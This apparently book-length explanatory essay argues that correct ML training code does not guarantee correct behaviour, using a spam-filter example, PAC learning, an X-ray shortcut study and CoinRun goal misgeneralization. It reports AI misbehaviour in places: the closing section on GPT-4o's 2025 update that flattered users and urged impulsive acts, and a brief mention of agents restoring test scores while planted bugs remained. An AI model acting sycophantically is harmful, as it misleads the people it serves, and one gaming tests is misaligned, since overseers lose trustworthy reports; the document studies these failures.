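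Accuracy figures are also conditional. "This filter is 88 percent accurate" means that if future mail resembles the held-out mail, the filter will put about 88 percent of it in the right folder. People who quote an accuracy figure tend to leave out the assumption about future inputs. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues count such assumptions about the source of the inputs as an important class of specification.

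We also cannot prove in the ordinary way that $\psi$ is the right requirement, because the proof would need a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare $\psi$ with, and none exists. Russell and colleagues add that people who verify software often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

### Proofs and the moon

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who discussed the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen.

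In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Designers work only with a model of the world (in the engineer's sense, a simplified description), which has to leave most things out to be useful. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but it doesn't compare the model with the world, so the program can be proved correct even if the model leaves out the moon.

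Smith also showed that a program can meet its specification without doing what the programmer wanted. Suppose a program must split a number $C$ into factors, and the specification requires only that $A \times B = C$. The program could always return 1 and the number itself, such as 1 and 14 for 14, and be proved correct. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the next version could return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification.

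He thought that computer scientists should call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought the proofs had some value, since trying to construct one often reveals mistakes. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, later made a similar argument in a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing. She wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

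Writing down $\varphi$ narrows the gap that Smith described, because people can check a written assumption. If someone had written "Every large radar echo from that direction is a missile", somebody might have thought of the moon. But this helps only with assumptions that someone has noticed.

Learned models are in a slightly better position than the programs Smith had in mind. Ana's held-out messages come from her real mailbox, so scoring the filter on them tests it against a small part of the world. But the filter still represents each message by two words, which leaves out the sender's identity, just as the radar designers' model left out the moon.

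### The dispute over specifications

Researchers disagree about whether a learned model has a specification. Kästner says it doesn't, because developers use machine learning when they can't write the rules down, as with the signs of cancer in a scan. They have a goal and some examples, but nothing that determines the right answer for an arbitrary scan. In ordinary software, a function that returns the next day's date is buggy if it gets a single date wrong, and nobody would accept it as "95 percent accurate". A cancer model, however, isn't rejected over one wrong prediction. Random noise doesn't explain the difference, since most models always give the same answer to the same input.

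Kästner concludes that a model should be judged by whether it fits the problem well enough to be useful. He compares models with Newton's laws, which are wrong at very high speeds but excellent in everyday life. On this view, evaluating a model is validation rather than verification. Training corresponds to requirements engineering in an ordinary project, where people work out what a system should do. The model itself is a kind of specification derived from data. He recommends that people stop speaking of "model bugs" or a model's correctness.

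The argument is convincing about complete specifications, but "useful enough" needs a threshold, which someone can write down. For example, a model can fail the requirement "find four cancers in five". Kästner's lecture lists fairness and robustness among the requirements a model should be consistent with. He also co-wrote a 2023 workshop paper, with Lewis, Wu and others, that proposes specifications for models that resemble those for software and help people negotiate conflicting expectations. He therefore disagrees with the other camp less than the slogan "no specification" suggests.

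Seshia and colleagues make up the other camp. They concede that a formal specification is very hard, if not impossible, to write for a task that imitates human perception. They argue that partial specifications are still worth having, and they collect many kinds. For a network $f$ that approves loans, one of them is monotonicity:

$$x_1 \preceq x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \preceq f(x_2)$$

If two applicants differ only in income and the bank approves the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too. A tester can check this without knowing which applicants deserve a loan. Similarly, a detector should still find a car when the car appears elsewhere in the picture, and small changes to an input should not change the answer. These requirements have the same form as the metamorphic relations used to test code, but they express what people want from the model rather than what the algorithm implies.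 When a network learns an exact task, such as sorting a list, even a complete specification is possible.

For perception, they specify the whole system instead, as Seshia and Sadigh had preferred to. They write the minimum-distance rule for an automatic braking system as

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(\text{car}, \text{obstacle}) > \Delta\big]$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. The rule doesn't define what an obstacle looks like to a camera. For the same reason, it doesn't supply a specification for the network that looks for obstacles. In their earlier work, it only told testers where to search for failures.

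A model that violates a partial specification is wrong, but a useless model can satisfy one. A network that refuses every loan is monotone and gives similar applicants similar answers. It also treats every group identically, so it passes several of the fairness definitions that Seshia and colleagues list. Similarly, a car that never moves satisfies the braking rule. Even when a model meets its partial specifications, somebody still has to measure how often it is right.

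Some researchers have tried to specify perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to represent a property that nobody can write down. A verifier could then check, for example, that the driving network slows the car whenever the second network recognises a stop sign. The paper suggests that regulators might supply such networks as references. Using a second network makes the requirement precise enough to verify, but that network is also learned and may be wrong about stop signs. *AutoSpec* (2024) describes a system that generates specifications automatically and reports that they outperform expert-written ones in four domains. People would still have to decide whether a generated specification describes what they want.

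Groce and colleagues need no specification because they define a failure as any output the user judges to be wrong. This works well for email, since Ana can judge any message even though she can't state her rules. It works less well for cancer, where a patient's or even a doctor's judgement can be wrong.

Under this definition, a test requires an explicit decision by the user, so a misfiled message that Ana never looks at is not a failure, and she could reduce failures to zero by not checking. The definition makes more sense if it covers the verdict she would give on seeing the message, but then testers have to estimate verdicts that nobody has given. Groce and colleagues did something like this in their large automated experiments, using a "gold standard" set of labels in place of the user.

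These positions are compatible for most real systems. Ana's company can write down a few rules, set an acceptable error rate and let Ana decide what counts as an error. The field lacks an agreed way of doing this. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a conference paper on requirements for machine learning, still describes a systematic process as something developers need.

### Hard cases

Suppose Ana once dragged a batch of her dentist's invoices into Family by mistake, and the filter now sends every dental invoice there. This behaviour is correct according to the training labels but wrong in Ana's judgement, so the labels need correcting. If some of the mislabelled invoices are in the held-out data, repeating her mistake even raises the filter's measured accuracy.

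This happens in well-known data too. Liem and Panichella (2020) point out in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that a perfectly trained model matches its labels, including any that are wrong. They ran four well-known image classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each picture has one official label out of a thousand. On 2,269 pictures, or 4.5 percent, none of the four had the official label among its five best guesses. They treated such agreement among strong models as a hint that the label might be wrong, though some pictures are just difficult and models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. The list of labels also has obvious problems. It includes both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "laptop" and "notebook". A model that answers "laptop" for a picture labelled "notebook" is counted as wrong, even though its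 answer is right by nearly any other standard.

Ana and her sister might want the same message filed differently. Separate filters could each follow one sister's standard, but a shared filter for a shared mailbox will misfile every message they disagree about for one of them. If they disagree about 10 percent of their mail, the filter's accuracy, averaged over the two sisters, can't exceed 95 percent, because it can satisfy only one of them on that 10 percent. Better training won't change that. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, or the company has to tell the filter who is reading. Smith raised the same difficulty about weapons systems, where the public, the president, the engineers and the technician who writes the program may all intend different things.

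Finally, suppose the company promises that the filter is 95 percent accurate, and the filter misfiles one message. The output is wrong, but the company hasn't broken its promise. If a filter is exactly 95 percent accurate and its errors are independent, it has a more than 99 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 messages. Smith noted that people talk about each other in the same way, calling a particular action correct or incorrect but a person reliable.

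The promise also doesn't specify which messages the filter may misfile. If five of Ana's next 100 messages come from her sister, and the filter misfiles exactly those five, it is still 95 percent accurate. Ana could fairly complain only if the company had also promised something about mail from her sister.

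## Why correct code does not guarantee correct behaviour

Ana's filter put the anniversary message in the wrong folder even though its code had no bugs. A general argument with three premises explains how this can happen:

1. Implementation correctness means only that the model is the one the algorithm prescribes for this data, objective and seed.
2. Whether that model behaves as people want also depends on the data, the objective, the algorithm's preferences among rules that fit equally well, and the inputs the model meets in use.
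3. A test of the code examines none of these.

So even a perfect test of the code can't establish that the model behaves as people want. (The reverse inference fails too. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), AI agents repairing training code sometimes restored its test score while planted bugs remained.)

The first premise only restates a definition. The second is easier to judge with an example.

### A spam filter without a bug

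Suppose the company that makes Ana's email program also makes a spam filter. The filter marks a message as spam if it contains any word on a list. The company has chosen 20 candidate words, including "invoice", "overdue" and "free", and the learning algorithm chooses which go on the list. It returns the list that gives the fewest mistakes on the training messages. If several lists tie, it takes the shortest, and if those tie too, the first in alphabetical order. There are $2^{20}$ possible lists, about a million, so the code can try them all.

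The company trains the filter on 2,000 messages from student volunteers. Of these, 300 are spam, all of them fake bills that contain both "invoice" and "overdue". The students receive no genuine invoices, and none of their legitimate messages contains either word. A list with only "invoice", only "overdue", or both therefore makes no mistakes on these messages. The two one-word lists tie for shortest, and the algorithm returns "invoice" because it comes first alphabetically.

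After Ana installs the filter, it marks an emailed bill from her plumber as spam. Of the 200 messages she sorted earlier, 32 contain "invoice", and the filter would mark all of those as spam too. Yet the filter made no mistakes on its training data, and its code implements the algorithm correctly.

The same code could have produced a better filter. If the training data had included one genuine invoice without the word "overdue", the "invoice" list would have made a mistake and the algorithm would have returned "overdue" instead. The algorithm would also have returned "overdue" on the original data if the designers had broken ties in reverse alphabetical order. If a student rather than Ana had installed the filter, it would have worked very well without any change.

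Correct code can produce different lists depending on the objective. Suppose there are ten more messages that contain "free" and no other candidate word, six of them spam and four legitimate. Putting "free" on the list causes four mistakes and leaving it off causes six, so an algorithm that minimises mistakes puts it on. But the company might decide that losing a legitimate message is five times as bad as letting spam through. The weighted total is then 20 with "free" on the list and 6 with it off, so an algorithm that minimises this total leaves it off.

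More than one rule usually fits the data, so a learning algorithm must favour some rules over others. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the term "inductive bias" for a restriction on the rules that an algorithm may return. Designers choose this restriction before training, so they should ideally base it on what they already know about the problem. For example, someone who knew how offices work might have kept "invoice" off the list of candidates.

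The restriction can also leave no available rule that expresses what the user wants. Groce and colleagues call this underfitting and list it among the reasons a correctly implemented classifier fails. If fake and genuine bills used exactly the same words, for example, no word list could separate them.

The third premise holds even though testers run training code on data, because they choose the data to reveal departures from the algorithm. A necessary metamorphic relation holds for every data set, and a proof of correctness covers every data set that meets its conditions. That makes them good checks of the code, but the code passes them whether the company trains it on students' mail or on Ana's, so testers can't use them to determine which of the two filters will suit her. Similarly, a tester can confirm that the code counts mistakes accurately without learning whether the company should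 weight some mistakes more heavily.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory has theorems that relate how well a rule fits its training data to how well it performs on new data. These theorems usually use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) calls PAC learning a classic criterion for supervised learning.

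The simplest theorem concerns an algorithm that picks a rule from a finite set $H$ and always finds one that fits all $m$ training examples. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, give it in this form. If

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The "probably" in the name refers to $\delta$, the chance of drawing a misleading sample, and the "approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate bad luck with a visitor to an island where 70 percent of the papayas are tasty. If the visitor tries five papayas, there is a 0.24 percent chance that all five taste bad.

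The proof is short. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and gets $m$ independent examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most

$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

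Requiring the right-hand side to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

For the spam filter, $|H| = 2^{20}$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the bound is

$$m \ge \frac{13.86 + 4.61}{0.01} \approx 1{,}847$$

A rule that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a nine in a billion chance of fitting all of 1,847 random examples. With about a million rules to choose from, the chance that any rule at least this inaccurate fits all of them is still below 1 percent.

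The company's 2,000 examples are enough. If the students' mail meets the theorem's other conditions, the company can be 99 percent confident that its filter misfiles at most 1 percent of such mail. A filter can meet that standard and still misfile every invoice Ana receives.

Ana's sister gets fewer invoices. Suppose that they make up 5 percent of her mail and that the rest resembles the students' mail. The theorem limits the errors on the 95 percent. It gives no limit for the 5 percent, a kind of mail that the company never sampled, so the filter might get all of it wrong. The guaranteed limit becomes

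$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595$$

The limit has risen from 1 percent to 5.95 percent. Collecting more mail from students reduces only the first term, so the limit can never fall below 5 percent. That floor is not overcautious, because the "invoice" filter misfiles the whole 5 percent.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, and each has to come from somewhere.

| Assumption | What it depends on |
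|---|---|
| The examples are independent draws from the same source as the inputs in use. | How the company gathers mail, who uses the filter, and what people send later |
| The labels are right by the standard that matters. | The people who did the labelling |
| $H$ is finite, and the designers fixed it before seeing the data. | The designers |
| Some rule in $H$ is right about every input. | The problem, and the choice of candidate words |
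| The chosen rule fits every training example. | The data, $H$ and the algorithm |

Correct code ensures none of these. It comes closest with the last one, because correct code for this algorithm will find a list that fits if there is one, but only because the algorithm prescribes an exhaustive search. Correct code for naive Bayes can put many training messages in the wrong folder, because naive Bayes doesn't require a perfect fit. The company can check the fit without inspecting the training code, by running the finished filter on the 2,000 messages.

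The assumption that the designers fixed $H$ in advance is easy to violate by accident. Schapire and Mittal present a tempting but wrong proof that avoids counting the rules, which would reduce the 1,847 examples to 461. It treats the chosen rule as if someone had picked it before seeing the sample, but the algorithm picked it because it fit the sample. The company would make a similar mistake if it searched the students' mail for the 20 most useful words and then applied the formula with $|H| = 2^{20}$, because it would have chosen from a much larger set.

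When Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David drop the assumption that some rule is perfect, they compare the chosen rule with the best one in $H$, which may itself be poor. For example, if 30 percent of the messages with a certain combination of words are spam and the rest are legitimate, any filter that looks only at those words will misclassify at least 30 percent of those messages.

Large models need far more data under this formula. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples for the same 1 percent. Russell and colleagues complained that bounds of this kind need prohibitively large samples and mostly concern unrealistic settings. Theorists have better measures than a count of rules, but the training data must still resemble the inputs in use.

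### Right on average and right every time

Even when the training data come from the right source, a model with a low error rate can get an important kind of input wrong every time. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, contrast ordinary statistical learning with exact learning, which requires the right answer on every input. They argue that success at statistical learning doesn't guarantee success at exact learning, and give comparing two numbers as one example.

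Suppose a company trains a program to decide whether a payment covers a bill. The program should accept any payment at least as large as the bill, but it could instead learn to accept only larger payments. The company generates training examples by picking both amounts at random from 0 to 1,048,575 cents. The two rules disagree only when the amounts are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs. A sample of 1,847 pairs has a 0.18 percent chance of containing an equal pair, and without one, both rules fit the data equally well.

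If the program learns the wrong rule, its error rate on random pairs is about one in a million. But when the company uses it on real customers, most of whom pay exactly what they owe, it marks nearly all of them as unpaid.

György and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two rules disagree on a share $p$ of the inputs from which the training examples come. For any learning algorithm given fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples, at least one of the two rules is such that, when it is the right one, the algorithm has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify it. In the payments example, this threshold is 524,288 examples. For the word lists "invoice" and "overdue", $p$ is zero on the students' mail, so no number of student messages would be enough.

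Exact learning is still possible under the theorem, because designers can choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. György and colleagues show that one algorithm, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, can learn the payment rule exactly from a well-chosen set of at most 82 examples. Designers can also build a preference for a particular rule into the algorithm. For example, an algorithm that always returns "at least as large", whatever the data, would get this task right but be useless for almost any other.

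The training objective can also cause incorrect behaviour. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which a transformer, the type of network behind language models, started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly. Further training to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) could destroy that solution. This can happen without a coding error, because other weights may score better on the objective.

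György and colleagues also list mistakes that language models of the time made in arithmetic and planning, and conclude that researchers should aim for exact learning in deductive reasoning. They concede that newer models often avoid these mistakes, so the list is a weak basis for predictions, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Their conclusion applies only where rules determine the right answer to every question. They accept that exact learning is out of reach where only data define the answer, as in image recognition. Ana's filing is more like image recognition, and she would probably accept an error rate of 1 percent, provided the errors didn't include all her bills.

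### Is it a bug in the data?

Some people would reply that the spam filter does have a bug, and that the bug is in the students' mail. This objection is based on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, which argues that a neural network's source code usually consists of its architecture (the rough layout, with the weights still to fill in) and the data set that defines the desired behaviour. Training then "compiles" the data into the finished program, much as a compiler translates source code into machine instructions. When the network fails on rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code.

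The comparison is a good one, but it supports the claim that correct code does not guarantee correct behaviour, rather than refuting it. If training is compiling, then the training code is the compiler. A correct compiler faithfully translates a payroll program that underpays everyone, so testing the compiler is no way to test the payroll program. Counting the data as part of the program gives testers more to examine, but a test of the training code still covers no more than it did. Karpathy himself warned that networks can "silently fail" by adopting biases in their training data.

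The comparison also becomes awkward when someone tries to find the bug. A programmer can point to the wrong line in the payroll program, but the 2,000 student messages are all labelled correctly. The problem comes from missing genuine invoices, so there is no faulty example to point to.

Groce and colleagues quote a standard engineering definition of a fault as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program." They note that most writing on testing also assumes that a fault has a location where someone can correct it. They define a fault by the corrections available, so it doesn't need a location. Under this definition, the plumber's lost bill has a different fault for each person who could do something about it.

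| Who | What they can change | The fault, for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The labels on her own mail | The training data contain none of her genuine invoices. |
| Ana, if the program allows exceptions | Explicit rules | No rule lets the plumber's mail through. |
| The people who collect the data | The training set | All the messages come from students. |
| An engineer | The candidate words | "Invoice" is one of the candidates. |
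| The algorithm's designer | How the algorithm settles ties | It uses alphabetical order. |

Any of these corrections would fix the bill. Researchers who study faults in code also sometimes identify them from their corrections. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) describes a study that compared each faulty program with its repaired version and recorded several faults if the repair changed several parts of the model. With this method, if two engineers repair the same failure differently, the researchers will record different faults.

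The account by Groce and colleagues is useful for someone who has to fix a filter, but it doesn't determine which correction is best. Letting the plumber's mail through helps with only one sender, and reversing the alphabetical order helps only by luck. Collecting mail from people with jobs would probably prevent other failures nobody has noticed yet, which is a good reason to call the students-only sample the main fault. The account also oddly implies that if Ana can't change anything, the filter has no fault for her, although it keeps losing her bills.

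Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "bug". *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a machine-learning bug as a difference between a component's existing and required behaviour, which makes the lost bill a bug. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) doesn't treat a wrong classification alone as proof of a bug in the program. People on either side can agree that the code follows the algorithm, that the filter loses genuine invoices and that different data would have prevented this, in which case they disagree only about whether to call the loss a bug.

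They may still disagree about where to look for the problem, and this affects whether they find it. A team that hears "bug" and spends a month reviewing the spam filter's training code will find nothing wrong, but someone who reads a few dozen of the students' messages might notice that none of them is a real bill.

Whether an error is called a bug can also affect who takes the blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) says that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning rather than a bug, and that presenting harmful errors as unavoidable may make it harder to hold anyone responsible. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that such errors make it harder to reason conclusively about causes and fault, however people distinguish bugs from features. Some error is unavoidable in most learned models, but a single genuine invoice in the training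 data would have prevented this one. If the company's contract offers customers compensation for bugs, Ana should ask for a definition of "bug" before she signs.

### Putting good behaviour into the specification

Another way to resist the argument is to change the algorithm's specification from "return the shortest list with the fewest mistakes" to "return a list that files the user's mail properly". Any code that met this specification would, by definition, produce a filter that behaves correctly. *Machine Learning with Requirements* likewise argues that specifying and verifying requirements can greatly reduce the risk of unintended behaviour.

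An engineer couldn't implement that sentence, because proper filing still has no specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) identifies this lack as characteristic of learned models. If the company could write a specification as a program, it could usually ship that program instead of training a model.

The exceptions are tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy argues that learned software easily automates whatever people can verify, such as mathematics and code, because a network can practise against an automatic check. Practice doesn't guarantee anything about a new problem. But if the system also runs the check in use and releases only the answers that pass, correct code does guarantee that no answer failing the check is released, however bad the model is. A computer can check a proof this way, but it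 can't check whether Ana wants a message in her inbox.

The specification must also define how the training data relate to the user. Ana's neighbour Bruno pays all his bills in person and wants every emailed invoice treated as spam. He and Ana install filters trained on the same student mail, with the same settings and seed, so the algorithm returns the same list for both of them, and it will be wrong for one of them. No code can satisfy a specification that requires correct filing for both users from that data alone.

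The specification therefore needs a condition, such as "if the training messages are a large enough random sample of this user's own mail, with the right labels". It also has to allow for unlucky samples and a small share of errors. With those changes, and the assumption that some available rule is perfect, it becomes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's definition of PAC learning. Engineers can implement this specification and could even prove that they have, but whoever collects the data is responsible for making the condition true. The spam filter's algorithm already meets the specification, by the theorem above. The filter still loses the plumber's bill because the students' messages are not a sample of Ana's mail.

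The company could add a specific requirement by collecting 50 genuine invoices and having the training code reject any list that marks one of them as spam, returning no filter if every list fails. Correct code would then guarantee that any filter it returns lets those 50 invoices through, so the objection is right about any requirement that someone can state and a program can check before release. But someone first has to realise that invoices matter, and the guarantee covers only those 50. If none of them contains "overdue", the algorithm can still return the "overdue" list. The plumber's next email, a reminder that Ana's bill is overdue, would then go to spam.

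## How faithful training has produced wrong behaviour

The spam filter that loses the plumber's bill is invented, but real models have gone wrong in similar ways, including X-ray readers and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Most of the known cases had one of four causes: the training data contained a shortcut that didn't work elsewhere, several behaviours fitted the data and an arbitrary factor determined which one the model learned, the objective rewarded the wrong thing, or training on a narrow task changed the model's behaviour far outside that task.

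It is often unclear whether the training code was correct in these cases, because people who report a failure seldom report tests of the code. The evidence is usually indirect. If the same code produces good behaviour with one data set and bad behaviour with another, the data are more likely than the code to be the cause. A bug is also less likely when separate groups get the same result.

### An X-ray model that recognised hospitals

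In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained their highest-scoring model on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

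The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new scans from Mount Sinai and NIH but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, both well below its score on the two sets combined.

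The mixed set is easier because a scan's hospital helps predict its label. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of scans were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent at NIH, so a model can do well by rating every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that a program that ranked scans only by hospital would score 0.861.

A network can easily tell which hospital a scan came from. One trained to do this was right about more than 99.9 percent of the scans from each of two hospitals. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network did not need it. In a sample of NIH scans, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

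To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new scans from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
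| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had learned from when the rates were equal. When they were unequal, it did much better at those hospitals, but no better and perhaps somewhat worse in Indiana.

Some arithmetic shows how much the hospital alone is worth. In the first row, 99 percent of the patients with pneumonia are at Mount Sinai, and 52.6 percent of the patients without it are at NIH. A program that knew only the hospital, and so tied on any two patients from the same one, would have an AUC on that mix of

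$$0.99 \times 0.526 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.99 \times 0.474 + 0.01 \times 0.526) \approx 0.76$$

On the balanced mix, the same program would score 0.5.

This experiment is also the best evidence that the training was faithful. Zech and colleagues don't report testing their training code, so a bug is possible. But the same code trained all five models, and a bug that made networks bad at recognising pneumonia wouldn't explain a gap that closes when the two hospitals have equal pneumonia rates. A test of the code, such as comparing it with a second implementation, would have given the same result for all five models.

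Using a model only at the hospital that supplied its data doesn't necessarily keep it from learning irrelevant cues. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans with no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1 percent for inpatients and 32.8 percent for the emergency department. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images by hand.

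The figures have two weaknesses. There were only 39 cases of pneumonia among the Indiana scans, so the model's 0.815 there has a wide margin of error, from 0.745 to 0.885. Also, the labels for Mount Sinai counted a scan as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which is a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Part of the difference in rates is therefore a difference in labelling. (The shortcut works just as well either way.)

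A model that scores well on one collection of X-rays may score worse on another. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on its original test data and 0.67 on a second collection, of 5,893 patients from the same institution, so a change of hospital can't explain the drop. The second collection continued for 11 months after the first had ended, so the patients or the equipment may have changed. The two scores don't show that the model used a shortcut, and they don't rule out a fault in the code.

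### Behaviour that the data leave open

A shortcut improves a model's training score, but sometimes two rules score exactly the same, and something unrelated to the task determines which one the model learns. In the spam filter, it was alphabetical order, but it could have been a random seed. The company couldn't have told from the score on held-out student mail which rule its filter had learned.

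In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that real models that differed only in their random seed scored similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests. In these tests, researchers choose or alter the inputs to probe for a particular weakness.

All of these models would pass a test of the code, including the one that does worst on the stress test, because each is a correct result of the same algorithm. A bug could in principle produce a similar pattern, for example by distorting the random starting weights, but only if it left the scores on held-out data almost unchanged.

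The best-known example of training data that left a whole strategy undetermined comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program (called an agent) tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

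The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still moved through the level competently, but many missed the coin and went to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had required the same moves in every training level, so the reward never favoured one over the other. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help, for the same reason that more student mail wouldn't help the spam filter. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still learned the wrong goal after training on 100,000 different levels.

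The training was very probably faithful. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points, and other researchers reproduced the failure. One replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), also removed the failure by changing only the levels. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a training level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the failure became less frequent as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. A test of the code would only have confirmed that the agent received 10 points for each coin.

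*CoinRun* also describes a fix that keeps the coin on the right during rewarded training. An agent called ACE continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin. The method still depends on showing the agent levels that distinguish getting the coin from going right, so someone has to think of collecting them.

The same problem arises with the values that language models learn. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller set of examples so that it behaves well (fine-tuning). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then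 adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed.

The fine-tuning examples evidently fitted both sets of values, and the documents determined which set each model learned. This is more encouraging than if a random seed had made the difference, because developers can choose the documents. But testing only the fine-tuning code would not reveal the difference between the models, because the code did exactly the same thing to both.

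### Rewarding the wrong thing

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

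OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company thinks this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

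A small change in weighting can be enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs have a weight of 20 percent, the candid reply wins:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.66 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

At 30 percent the totals are 0.64 for the candid reply and 0.66 for the flattering one, so training now favours flattery. Code that calculates both sums correctly will pass any test of the arithmetic. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not give its weights.)

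OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good. |
| An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it. |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not among the problems explicitly flagged. |
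| Safety tests | These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one. |

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If people reward flattery in training, they'll probably reward it in a trial too. OpenAI went with the good test results despite a few testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

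The updated model's behaviour was wrong by OpenAI's own Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. It is less certain that the training was faithful. OpenAI blames the combination of rewards and doesn't mention a coding error, but it called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but an outsider can't rule out that one of them also contained a bug.

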